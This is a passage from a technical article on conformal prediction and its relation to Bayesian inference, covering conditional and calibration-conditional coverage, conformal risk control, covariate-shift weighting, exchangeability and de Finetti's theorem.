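Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, work between these extremes. They start from the fact that exact 90% coverage at every input is equivalent to the condition

$$E\Big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-0.9\big)\Big]=0\quad\text{for every function } f,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is one if the set contains the outcome and zero otherwise. A non-negative $f$ acts as a set of weights on the inputs, so each such $f$ stands for one covariate shift. Asking for all functions is impossible, but the analyst can ask for a smaller family.

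If the family contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If the family contains every weighted combination of the indicators of A and B, the condition gives 90% coverage in each group and therefore under every mix of the two. The groups may overlap, which a Mondrian partition does not allow. For example, an analyst can ask for coverage among women and among people over 65 without a separate calibration group for each combination.

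The method replaces the single threshold with a quantile of the scores that varies with the input. It estimates this quantile by quantile regression, including the new case with its candidate outcome in the fit. For families of shifts built from finitely many features, coverage is at least 90% under every shift in the family. For very rich families, the guarantee is only approximate.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports two drawbacks of this flexibility. Each new case requires computation, and the sets in its experiments were significantly larger than optimal, partly because the guarantee is stronger.

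*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) adapts the approach to language models, where prediction sets can have the right marginal coverage but cover too often on easy prompts and too rarely on hard ones. The analyst again has to choose which prompt features matter.

### Making coverage more even

Other methods aim for more even coverage without specifying groups. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) distinguishes two routes, one of which builds the score from estimated quantiles of the outcome at each input, so that the interval is wider where outcomes are noisier. Dividing the absolute error by an estimate of the noise has a similar effect. In the two-group example, with the correct noise levels, a single threshold of 1.64 on the scaled error gives 90% coverage in both groups.

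The other approach gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs are close to the new one. Weighting alone loses the marginal coverage guarantee, but localised conformal prediction restores it by calibrating again. It replaces each case's score with the weighted share of nearby scores below it, then sets the threshold using those shares. Both approaches can keep marginal coverage, but how evenly they cover different inputs depends on the quality of the estimates or on how smoothly the noise varies.

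Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, instead put a limit on the size of the conditional errors. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the miss rate at input $x$. Marginal coverage bounds the average of $\alpha(X)$ by $\alpha$, and coverage at every input bounds its maximum. Lee and Ren aim for something in between, such as

$$\sqrt{E\big[\alpha(X)^2\big]}\le\alpha .$$

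Squaring the miss rates before averaging them gives large ones more weight. For the split conformal intervals in the two-group example, the average miss rate is 10%, but the root mean square is 17%. Reducing the root mean square to 10% with a single threshold would require an interval of $\pm3.01$, which covers 99.7% of A and 68% of B.

With continuous inputs, each input has only one outcome, which is not enough to estimate a squared miss rate. Lee and Ren therefore control a smoothed version, in which the miss rate at a location is a weighted average over nearby inputs. They split the calibration cases into pairs, draw a random location for each pair and weight the pair by how close both inputs are to it. The probability that two independent cases near the same location both miss is roughly the square of the local miss rate. They therefore choose the smallest threshold at which the weighted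 share of double misses, plus a small finite-sample correction, is at most $\alpha^2$.

This gives an exact finite-sample guarantee for the smoothed miss rate, except that Lee and Ren have to estimate the normalisation of the weights from the training inputs. With a 90% target, the chance that the local miss rate reaches 20% is at most 25%, compared with at most 50% under marginal coverage alone. Using a higher power than the square would give tighter limits, but it would take much more data to produce intervals of a practical width.

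Lee and Ren tested the new method with an 80% coverage target and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 up to $x=8$ and 5 beyond it. With the absolute error from a linear regression as the score, split conformal prediction had high miss rates for some inputs, probably those above 8. The new method reduced miss rates for most inputs by widening the intervals. When the score came from estimated quantiles instead, split conformal prediction did well in both regions, and the two methods gave similar intervals.

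## Guarantees for the calibration data actually observed

Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets as well as inputs, but an analyst usually calibrates once and applies the same threshold to every new case. The conformal set from Czuber's ten calibration counts would still have 86% coverage no matter how many new counts the students recorded.

This analyst needs to know about calibration-conditional coverage, which is the coverage on new cases once the calibration data are fixed. We can't compute it without knowing the data source, but we can work out exactly how it varies from one calibration set to another.

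### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Let $F(q)$ be the probability that a new case's score is at most $q$. The split conformal threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, $S_{(k)}$, so its coverage is $F(S_{(k)})$. Applying $F$ to a score turns it into a percentile. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, their percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

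$$F(S_{(k)})\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

Its mean is $p=k/(n+1)$, the marginal coverage from the rank argument, and its variance is $p(1-p)/(n+2)$. The chance that coverage falls below some level $c$ is a binomial probability, because the $k$-th smallest number is below $c$ exactly when at least $k$ of the $n$ numbers are. For a 90% target:

| Calibration cases | Rank $k$ | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Below 85% |
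|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 35% | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 45% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 48% | under 0.001% |

Czuber's students were not especially unlucky. With ten continuous scores, 22% of calibration sets would give coverage of 86% or less. (Counts are discrete, so this is only approximate for the urn.)

The chance that coverage falls below 90% rises towards a half as the calibration set grows, because the distribution of coverage narrows around 90% from both sides. But the shortfalls become tiny, so this chance alone is a poor measure of harm.

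An analyst who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% can use a higher-ranked calibration score as the threshold. With 100 calibration cases, the threshold is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises mean coverage to 95%. With 1,000 cases, it is the 916th instead of the 901st, and mean coverage is 91.5%. A finite threshold requires at least 29 cases instead of nine. Statisticians call such thresholds distribution-free tolerance limits. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) traces the idea to a 1941 paper by S. S. Wilks.

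### Risk control for losses other than a miss

Some errors are a matter of degree. If a program lists the objects in a photograph, a natural loss is the fraction of the objects present that the list omits. A setting $\lambda$ controls the length of the list, and lengthening the list never increases the loss.

Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction to losses like this one. It needs a known maximum loss $B$ and a loss $\ell(z,\lambda)$ for case $z$ that never rises as $\lambda$ increases. For a target $\alpha$, it picks the smallest $\lambda$ with

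$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha .$$

To see why this works, suppose we knew the new case's loss as well and chose $\lambda$ so that all $n+1$ losses averaged at most $\alpha$. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss would be at most $\alpha$. We don't know its loss, so the formula uses $B$ instead. This can only increase $\lambda$ and reduce the loss. If the loss is one for a miss and zero otherwise, the rule is split conformal prediction.

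Using the maximum loss $B$ is often more conservative than necessary, since a cautious setting may rule out losses near $B$. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a method that reduces this conservatism.

Conformal risk control bounds the expected loss averaged over calibration sets. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead keep the risk (the expected loss on new cases at the chosen $\lambda$) below $\alpha$ for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each $\lambda$ and picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which the bound is below $\alpha$ there and at every larger $\lambda$. It needs no correction for trying many settings because the risk never increases with $\lambda$, so the method can pick a $\lambda$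 whose risk exceeds $\alpha$ only if the bound fails where the risk crosses $\alpha$.

### Expected loss as the area under an unknown curve

Snell and Griffiths obtain the same kind of guarantee using Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an integral when we know the function at only a few points. It puts a prior on the function, conditions on the known values and computes a posterior for the integral.

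The integral here is the expected loss at a fixed $\lambda$. Let $K(t)$ be the quantile function of the loss, so that $K(0.8)$ is the value that 80% of losses do not exceed. The expected loss is the area under this curve:

$$L=\int_0^1 K(t)\,dt .$$

Each calibration loss $\ell_i$ is the height of the curve at some level $t_i$. The analyst observes $\ell_i$ but not $t_i$, and two facts make up for the missing level.

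The curve never falls, so between the levels of two neighbouring losses it is at most the larger loss. Beyond the last level it is at most $B$. Let $\ell_{(1)}\le\dots\le\ell_{(n)}$ be the sorted losses, with $\ell_{(n+1)}=B$, and let $u_i$ be the $i$-th gap between neighbouring levels. Then $L\le\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}u_i\ell_{(i)}$ for every possible curve, so no prior on the curve's shape is necessary.

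The levels are also percentiles, so for continuous losses they behave like $n$ independent uniform numbers. The $n+1$ gaps then have a Dirichlet$(1,\dots,1)$ distribution, which treats all ways of dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ pieces as equally likely. Replacing the unknown gaps with random ones gives

$$L^+=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}U_i\,\ell_{(i)},\qquad (U_1,\dots,U_{n+1})\sim\text{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1).$$

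Snell and Griffiths choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which $L^+\le\alpha$ with probability at least 95%. Each gap has mean $1/(n+1)$, so the mean of $L^+$ is the quantity that conformal risk control compares with $\alpha$. Both conformal methods therefore use only the mean of $L^+$, not its spread.

Suppose four calibration losses are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the largest possible loss is 1. The mean of $L^+$ is $1.75/5=0.35$, but its 95th percentile is 0.63. With a target of 0.4, this setting would pass conformal risk control but fail the stricter test.

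### Three experiments

Snell and Griffiths ran 10,000 trials of each experiment, and aimed to exceed the target risk in at most 5% of them.

In a synthetic test, each trial had ten calibration cases. A case's loss was the share of four uniform random numbers that exceeded $\lambda$, so the true risk was $1-\lambda$, and the target was 0.4. Conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials and the new method in 0.11%. The conformal rule allows a total calibration loss of at most $11\times0.4-1=3.4$, so at most 13 of the 40 random numbers may exceed $\lambda$. The rule therefore selects a $\lambda$ below 0.6, which puts the risk above the target, when at most 13 of the numbers exceed 0.6. The probability of this is 21%, which matches the simulated rate.

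The 0.11% is far below the permitted 5%, so the new method was very conservative. Its average risk was 0.176, less than half the target, compared with 0.336 for conformal risk control. An analyst who knew that each loss came from four independent parts could treat the data as 40 yes-or-no cases and use a tolerance limit. That would exceed the target in 3.5% of trials, with an average risk of 0.27, so much of the new method's conservatism comes from assuming nothing about the losses.

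The test on real data used MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, in a set-up from Angelopoulos and Bates. Each trial used 1,000 calibration images, and the loss was the share of objects missing from the list. Snell and Griffiths's 2025 conference version adds an experiment with uneven noise. The input $x$ is uniform between 0 and 4, the outcome is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $x$, and 200 cases are used to set the width of an interval with a 90% coverage target.

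| Method | MS-COCO: trials above target | Labels per set | Uneven noise: trials above target | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 | 46.19% | 7.99 |
| Snell and Griffiths | 5.11% | 3.04 | 3.42% | 9.50 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 | 0.0% | 14.29 |

(The conference version has slightly different rates for the earlier experiments: 21.20% and 0.03% on the synthetic losses, and 45.05%, 5.43% and 0.0% on MS-COCO.)

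On MS-COCO, the additional assurance required only 4% more labels per set. But the guarantee does not extend to coverage at particular inputs. In the uneven-noise experiment, an interval of length 9.50 covers only about three quarters of outcomes at $x=4$, where the noise is largest. Snell and Griffiths call their guarantee "data-conditional" to distinguish it from input-conditional coverage.

### What is Bayesian about it

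Conformal risk control guarantees that the risk stays below the target on average over calibration sets, not for each one. In the synthetic test, its average risk was below the target of 0.4. In the uneven-noise experiment, the Beta law predicts that 46.6% of calibration sets will fall short of 90% coverage, close to the observed 46.19%. The experiments show that the conformal guarantee is weaker than many users may assume, but not that it failed. They also evaluate every method by how often it goes wrong over repeated calibration sets, which is a frequentist standard.

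By that standard, the new method is an old one when the loss is zero or one. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, the sorted losses are $k$ zeros and $n-k$ ones, plus the maximum of one. $L^+$ is then the sum of the last $n-k+1$ gaps, so

$$1-L^+\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

This is the Beta law of coverage again. Requiring $L^+\le0.1$ with 95% probability picks the same rank as the tolerance limit, for example the 96th of 100 scores. The 95th percentile of $L^+$ is also Clopper and Pearson's 1934 upper bound for the chance of an event, given how often it has happened. In the uneven-noise experiment, the tolerance limit allows 12 misses among the 200 calibration cases and should fail in 3.2% of trials. Snell and Griffiths observed failures in 3.42%.

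Risk-controlling prediction sets did poorly for a similar reason. Snell and Griffiths paired them with Hoeffding's inequality, which at a 95% confidence level adds $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ to the average loss. With 200 cases it adds 0.087, so a 10% target allows only two misses instead of 12. When Lou and Luo (2026) repeated the experiment with a tighter bound in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, most of the difference disappeared, leaving the Bayesian intervals only 3% shorter.

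For losses between zero and one, the formula is less familiar but not new. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, describes a confidence interval for the mean of a bounded quantity that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. Its upper end is computed by adding the largest possible value to the sample, averaging the $n+1$ values with Dirichlet weights and taking a percentile of the result, which is the percentile of $L^+$. Gaffke conjectured that the underlying test was valid, and Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved it for independent data and every sample size. Their theorem gives Snell and Griffiths's rule a frequentist guarantee that, for at least 95% of calibration sets, the risk at the chosen $\lambda$ is at most $\alpha$. This follows by the same crossing argument as for risk-controlling prediction sets.

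The bound also gives narrow intervals. For a quantity that can be 0, ½ or 1, Abraham found that 95% Gaffke intervals from 30 observations had an average width of 0.268, against 0.470 for Hoeffding's. Bayesian intervals with a standard prior were narrower, at 0.234, but their worst-case coverage was zero, because an equal-tailed interval leaves out the end of the scale and so always misses a mean that lies there. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, prove that Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the usual normal approximation in large samples, and show that it can be improved slightly.

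Snell and Griffiths' claim that their Bayesian bound holds for every sufficiently flexible prior needs a qualification. With 29 calibration cases and no misses, $L^+$ gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is at most 10%. An analyst might have been 99.9% sure beforehand that the miss rate was exactly 20%, with the remaining 0.1% spread evenly over all rates. By Bayes' theorem, this analyst should still be 98% sure of 20% after seeing the 29 cases. The prior rules out no miss rate, yet its posterior contradicts the bound.

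The discrepancy comes from the probabilities assigned to the gaps between the ordered losses. Before anyone sees the losses, their levels are uniform whatever the data source. Afterwards, the observed values and a prior on the source together change the probabilities of the levels. Snell and Griffiths acknowledge in a footnote to the conference version that their Dirichlet distribution conditions only on the order of the losses, not on their values. This amounts to assuming that a new loss is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ gaps. Datta and colleagues place this assumption in the fiducial tradition of R. A. Fisher, who wanted probability statements about unknown quantities without a prior. They show that conditioning an ordinary probability distribution for an exchangeable sequence cannot yield such predictions.

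The difference from a real Bayesian analysis can be small. With 100 zero-one losses and a uniform prior on the miss rate, Bayes' theorem also gives the 96th smallest score. A larger gain would have to come from an informative prior, which Snell and Griffiths leave to future work. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) puts a real prior, a Gaussian process, on how average set size depends on the threshold, but still uses $L^+$ to control coverage. Snell and Griffiths's preprint also quotes Jaynes's astronaut example, but a bound on average loss over future cases gives no probability for one particular vehicle.

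### When the new cases come from a different population

The Dirichlet distribution of the gaps requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Lou and Luo extend the method to covariate shift, using the density ratio $r(x)$ between the new and old inputs. They take the random case weights of the Bayesian bootstrap and multiply each by the case's ratio:

$$L_w^+=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n r(X_i)E_i\,\ell_i+\bar r\,E_{n+1}B}{\sum_{i=1}^n r(X_i)E_i+\bar r\,E_{n+1}} .$$

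The $E_i$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and $\bar r$ is the average ratio in the new population. If every ratio is one, $L_w^+$ equals $L^+$. The analyst uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which $L_w^+\le\alpha$ with 95% probability, or the weighted conformal threshold if that is larger.

Unequal weights make the calibration data less informative. The effective sample size is $(\sum r_i)^2/\sum r_i^2$, where $r_i=r(X_i)$. In the earlier example, where group B grows from a tenth to half of the population, 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 360.

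Lou and Luo tested the method on three shifts, estimating the ratios from the inputs. In the uneven-noise data, they moved the new inputs towards the noisy end. In PovertyMap, the task is to predict household wealth from satellite images, here for countries absent from the calibration data. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, they made hard pictures more common. The table shows the share of trials in which each method's miss rate exceeded 10%, which should be at most 5%.

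| Method | Uneven noise | PovertyMap | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and Griffiths, no weights | 92.3% | 29.0% | 100% |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, no weights | 85.2% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Weighted conformal risk control | 42.8% | 18.7% | 45.0% |
| Lou and Luo | 5.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

The improvement requires wider intervals. Under the uneven noise, their average length is 13.4, while the shortest interval with 90% coverage has length 10.6. The PovertyMap result includes only the 747 of 2,600 data splits in which the old and new inputs overlapped enough.

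More calibration data made the unweighted method worse in another synthetic test. Its risk exceeded the 40% target in 28% of trials with ten calibration cases and in all trials with 250. Like the posterior of a misspecified model, its estimate concentrated around the wrong value as the data grew. Lou and Luo's method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials with ten cases, which is sensible with so little data. With 250 cases it always found one, and its risk exceeded the target in 7.9% of trials.

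As that 7.9% suggests, a 95% posterior probability is no longer a 95% frequentist guarantee once the weights are unequal. Lou and Luo prove a separate bound for the risk at the chosen threshold. With high probability over calibration sets, it is at most

$$\alpha+B\,(\Delta_w\Delta_s+\Delta_{\text{shift}}+\eta_n).$$

$\Delta_w$ is the error in the estimated ratios, $\Delta_s$ measures how much the risk varies between inputs, and $\eta_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks with more data. Because $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_s$ are multiplied together, wrong weights do no harm if the score makes the miss rate the same at every input. Errors scaled by the correct noise level are such a score for groups A and B.

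The analyst cannot check the whole bound. When Lou and Luo estimated the Fashion-MNIST ratios from a less suitable set of features, the failure rate rose from 6.5% to 28.0%, but the effective sample size stayed at a reassuring 80% of the actual sample size. The remaining term, $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$, measures how much the dependence of outcomes on inputs has changed. Unlabelled data cannot reveal this change, so the analyst has to collect outcomes from the new population.

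## Exchangeability: the assumption both approaches share

When new cases come from a different population, they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the conformal guarantee fails unless the analyst can correct for the difference. Most Bayesian models also assume exchangeability, usually implicitly, because they treat the observations as independent draws from one distribution, given the parameter. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence can be represented as independent draws from one distribution, conditional on that distribution.

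### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster's probability for any sequence of coin tosses depends only on the number of heads, not on their order, and that this would remain so however long the sequence became. De Finetti proved that the probabilities must then have the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,d\pi(p),$$

where $s$ is the number of heads and $\pi$ is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. A Bayesian who believes that the tosses are independent with an unknown chance of heads $p$, and whose prior for $p$ is $\pi$, would calculate exactly the same probabilities. The forecaster ends up with a model and a prior without having assumed either.

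Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the general version, in which a whole distribution $F$ takes the place of $p$. The probability that the first observation falls in a set $B_1$, the second in $B_2$, and so on up to $B_n$, is

$$\int F(B_1)\,F(B_2)\cdots F(B_n)\;\pi(dF).$$

An infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws from an unknown distribution $F$, and the mixing weights $\pi$ act as the prior. The observed frequencies approach $F$ in the limit, so $\pi$ describes the forecaster's uncertainty about long-run frequencies.

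Exchangeable observations are usually dependent from the forecaster's point of view. With a uniform $\pi$, the probability of heads is 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 on the second if the first came up heads. After $n$ tosses with $s$ heads, it is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. A forecaster who considered the tosses independent would learn nothing from them and stay at 1/2.

The theorem leaves the choice of $\pi$ open. For numerical outcomes, $\pi$ can spread its weight over every possible $F$, but a normal model puts all of it on the normal distributions. Exchangeability does not justify that restriction, so the model can be misspecified even when the data are exchangeable. The rank argument behind conformal sets holds for every $\pi$, so it requires exchangeability but not the Bayesian's choice of $\pi$.

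### A forecaster's judgement or a property of the source

De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a judgement, which Fortini and Petrone illustrate with draws from an urn of balls in two colours. The urn's composition is fixed, and nobody picked it from a prior distribution. The forecaster's probabilities are exchangeable because the order of the draws gives the forecaster no information.

Conformal coverage is a probability under the real data source, so the data from that source must be exchangeable. If someone secretly removes white balls from an urn between draws, a forecaster who judged the draws exchangeable has still reported an honest opinion, but the conformal theorem no longer applies.

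The rank argument works for any exchangeable distribution, including the Bayesian's own. A Bayesian who judges the cases exchangeable must therefore agree, before seeing any data, that a 90% conformal set has at least a 90% chance of containing the truth. The Bayesian may revise this probability after seeing the data. For Czuber's counts, the split conformal procedure guaranteed 91% coverage and produced the set 12 to 22, but under the normal model with variance 14, that set has a posterior predictive probability of about 84%.

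An analyst can sometimes make the cases exchangeable by design, because a random shuffle makes any data set exchangeable (Vovk, 2026, *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*). Suppose a radiologist labels a random 100 of the 1,000 scans in a hospital's archive for calibration. The conformal sets for the other 900 then have the stated marginal coverage, however the archive was collected. Next year's scans were not part of the random selection, so their exchangeability with the calibration scans has to be assumed.

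### Where finite sequences differ

De Finetti's theorem applies only to exchangeable sequences that can be extended indefinitely. If one red card and one black card are shuffled and dealt, the two orders are equally likely, so the colours are exchangeable, but they never match. Two independent draws, each red with probability $p$, match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2 for every $p$. Therefore, no mixture of independent draws can reproduce the two cards.

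Vovk's paper is about how much the two assumptions can differ. For infinite sequences they practically coincide. The probability of an event under an exchangeable distribution is an average of its probabilities under independent draws. If that probability is at most 5% under every distribution of independent draws, it is also at most 5% under every exchangeable distribution, so no statistical test can reject one assumption without rejecting the other.

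With a fixed number of cases, the gap can be very large. If we shuffle and deal seven cards numbered 1 to 7, seven different values are certain. Now suppose that seven independent draws come from a single distribution. The probability of getting each number from 1 to 7 exactly once is highest when all seven are equally likely, and even then it is only

$$\frac{7!}{7^7}=\frac{5{,}040}{823{,}543}\approx 0.6\%.$$

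For $N$ cards the probability is $N!/N^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. Vovk proves that no event involving $N$ cases can separate the two assumptions by a larger factor. The gap is much smaller when there are few possible outcomes. For example, getting exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses can be certain under exchangeability but has a probability of at most 2.5% under independent tosses.

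Conformal prediction uses only the weaker assumption, exchangeability, but Vovk argues that it loses little information by doing so. A prediction method that is valid for independent draws has a conformal counterpart with similar sets, except on data that are themselves strong evidence against independence. Seven whole numbers between 1 and 7 without a repeat are such evidence. After six different numbers, a method that assumes independence could leave the missing number out of its prediction set, and this would cause a miss at most 0.6% of the time. A conformal method cannot exclude any value unless it may miss at least 14% of the time, because a conformal p-value based on seven cases is never below 1/7.

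The gap also matters little to a Bayesian whose cases are a small part of a long exchangeable sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that a short stretch of an exchangeable sequence of length $k$ is nearly a mixture of independent draws, with an error that shrinks like $1/k$.

Some conformal guarantees also require exchangeability at every sequence length, which by de Finetti's theorem means the data are a mixture of independent draws. For example, when a conformal predictor adds each outcome to its data before predicting the next and breaks ties at random, its misses at different steps are independent, so the share of misses converges to the target rate.

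### Equal chances for every gap

Before any data arrive, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the next observation, provided there are no ties. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, defends the further assumption, called $A_{(n)}$, that the ranks remain equally likely once the data are in. Given $n$ distinct values, the next observation then has probability $1/(n+1)$ of falling into each of the $n+1$ gaps: below the smallest value, between two neighbours, or above the largest.

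Harold Jeffreys had already used the rule for a third measurement, and a normal model supports it there. Take flat priors on the mean and on the logarithm of the standard deviation, and two observations a distance $d$ apart. The posterior predictive distribution is then a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, centred halfway between the observations, with scale $\sqrt3\,d/2$. The probability that the third observation falls between the first two is

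$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{d/2}{\sqrt3\,d/2}\right)=\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\pi}{6}=\frac13,$$

and by symmetry each outer gap also gets 1/3. With three or more observations, the normal model departs from the rule because it takes distances into account. If the observations are 0, 0.1 and 2, it gives the narrow gap between 0 and 0.1 a probability of about 2%, whereas $A_{(3)}$ gives it 25%.

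Hill recommends the rule when the analyst knows very little about the shape of the population. In one example, an analyst knows the weights of all but one of 100,000 male emperor penguins, no two of which weigh the same. Hill argues that the analyst should consider the missing weight equally likely to have any rank. He holds to this even if one known penguin weighs 1,000 pounds and all the others weigh less than 100, because a population with one giant may well contain another.

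The argument is less persuasive for small samples. Hill proved that anyone who accepts the rule at one sample size must accept it at all smaller ones. If the only penguin they had weighed was 1,000 pounds, they would have to give the next one an even chance of being heavier. Hill conceded that the rule is not always compelling for one observation, and treated it as an approximation whose small errors can accumulate as it is extended from large samples to smaller ones.

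### Why the rule cannot hold exactly

In 1968 Hill proved that no ordinary probability distribution satisfies the rule exactly if the observations are exchangeable and never tie. The case $n=1$ shows why. Choose any cutoff $t$. By the rule, and then by exchangeability,

$$P(t<X_1<X_2)=\tfrac12P(X_1>t),\qquad P(t<X_2<X_1)=\tfrac12P(X_1>t).$$

These two events cover every way both observations can exceed $t$. Adding their probabilities gives $P(\text{both exceed }t)=P(X_1>t)$, so with probability one, the second observation exceeds $t$ whenever the first does. The probability that any given cutoff separates the two observations is zero.

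But any two different numbers have a fraction between them, and the fractions can be written in a single list. Ordinary probability is countably additive, so if every event in a list has probability zero, the probability that at least one of them happens is also zero. The two observations would therefore have to be equal, although we assumed that they never are.

Lane and Sudderth (1978), in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, showed that the rule can hold at every sample size if probabilities only have to add up correctly over finitely many events (finite additivity). Someone with such beliefs can be certain that two observations will differ and, for any given fraction, certain that it will not lie between them.

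That person is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. For each fraction in the list, the person should be willing to give away a ticket that pays a small sum if the fraction separates the next two observations, since they believe this has no chance of happening. We halve the sum from one ticket to the next so the total stays finite. Some fraction will separate the observations, so the person is certain to lose money.

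Datta and colleagues apply these results to conformal prediction. They state that uniform ranks at every sample size cannot come from one countably additive exchangeable distribution, and that any finitely additive version is open to a Dutch book. They only sketch a general proof of the second claim, but the tickets show how such a book can work with two observations. They also say the conflict arises only when the rule holds at all sample sizes together. Hill's theorem is stronger, because one sample size is enough to produce the conflict if the rule has to hold whatever values the analyst observes.

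Hill, however, cites Lane and Sudderth for the opposite conclusion, that nobody can make a user of the rule a sure loser. The two conclusions are compatible because de Finetti's standard of coherence considers only finitely many bets at a time, and no finite number of the Dutch book's tickets guarantees a loss. Heath and Sudderth showed in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* that people are coherent by that standard exactly when their probabilities come from some finitely additive prior. Nobody can place infinitely many bets, so the Dutch book poses little practical danger. Hill also reports that the rule can arise as a limit of ordinary priors.

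### What the result means for conformal sets

If there are no inputs and the score is the outcome itself, the conformal sets at different levels have their ends at the observed values, so they mark out the same $n+1$ gaps. But conformal prediction does not assign each gap a probability given the data. The result applies only when an analyst adds that assignment by treating the sets as beliefs and revising those beliefs from one observation to the next. Datta and colleagues are clear that they object to this reading. Coverage still holds because it averages over data sets.

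In practice, it matters more that conformal prediction has no rule for revising the set. Suppose a conformal set for a patient's blood pressure runs from 120 to 150, and another sensor reading arrives before the doctor decides on treatment. A Bayesian whose model includes the sensor can condition the predictive distribution on the reading. An analyst using the conformal set cannot narrow it this way without losing its guarantee, and has to recalibrate on past cases that include the same reading.

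Datta and colleagues also argue that the two approaches rarely agree. They convert conformal sets into predictive distributions and prove that the rules that are both conformal and Bayesian form a "meagre" (topologically small) set among all predictive rules. Their proof relies on conformal rules using only a summary of the data, such as ranks or sorted errors. But Bayesian rules for exchangeable data also use only a summary, since they ignore the order of the observations. By the same argument, Bayesian rules form a meagre set on their own, so we learn little from the theorem about how close the two approaches are.

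### Martingale posteriors

Predictive Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood and prior with a prediction rule. If the rule produces an exchangeable sequence, it implies a prior. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions for exchangeability: the order of the past observations must not affect the prediction, and swapping the next two observations must not change their joint probability. These conditions are hard to satisfy, and many algorithms that update a prediction one case at a time violate the first.

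Martingale posteriors, which Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker introduced, need a weaker condition. The current prediction must equal the average of the next one, where the rule itself supplies the probabilities for the average. For a coin, let $p_n$ be the predicted probability of heads after $n$ tosses, and update it by

$$p_{n+1}=p_n+a_n\,(x_{n+1}-p_n),$$

where $x_{n+1}$ is one for heads and zero for tails. Under the rule, $x_{n+1}$ has mean $p_n$, so $p_{n+1}$ also has mean $p_n$, whatever the weights $a_n$. This makes the predictions a martingale, and because they stay between 0 and 1 they converge. The analyst simulates many long continuations of the data and records where the predictions settle. With suitably shrinking weights, the distribution of these limits is a posterior for the long-run share of heads.

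If $p_0=1/2$ and $a_n=1/(n+3)$, the rule is $(s+1)/(n+2)$ again, and the simulation reproduces the ordinary posterior under a uniform prior. With other weights, the analyst still avoids specifying a prior, but the posterior depends on the order of the data. For example, a rule that starts at 1/2 and moves halfway towards each of the first two results assigns 4.7% probability to two heads followed by a tail, but 7.8% to a tail followed by two heads. Fortini and Petrone interpret rules of this kind as exchangeable only asymptotically, which means that order stops mattering far into the sequence.

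### Partial exchangeability

Often the cases are exchangeable only within groups. For example, patients at one hospital may be exchangeable with each other but not with those at another. If reordering the patients within each hospital leaves the probabilities unchanged, an extension of de Finetti's theorem gives each hospital its own unknown distribution $F_j$, and the prior becomes a joint distribution for $F_1,\dots,F_k$. This joint prior controls how much the data from one hospital affect the predictions for another. The data have no such effect if the $F_j$ are independent, and all the patients are exchangeable if the $F_j$ are certain to be identical. Hierarchical models lie between these extremes.

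Partial exchangeability is also enough to justify a separate conformal threshold for each hospital. The score used to compute these thresholds can come from a hierarchical Bayesian model that uses data from all the hospitals.

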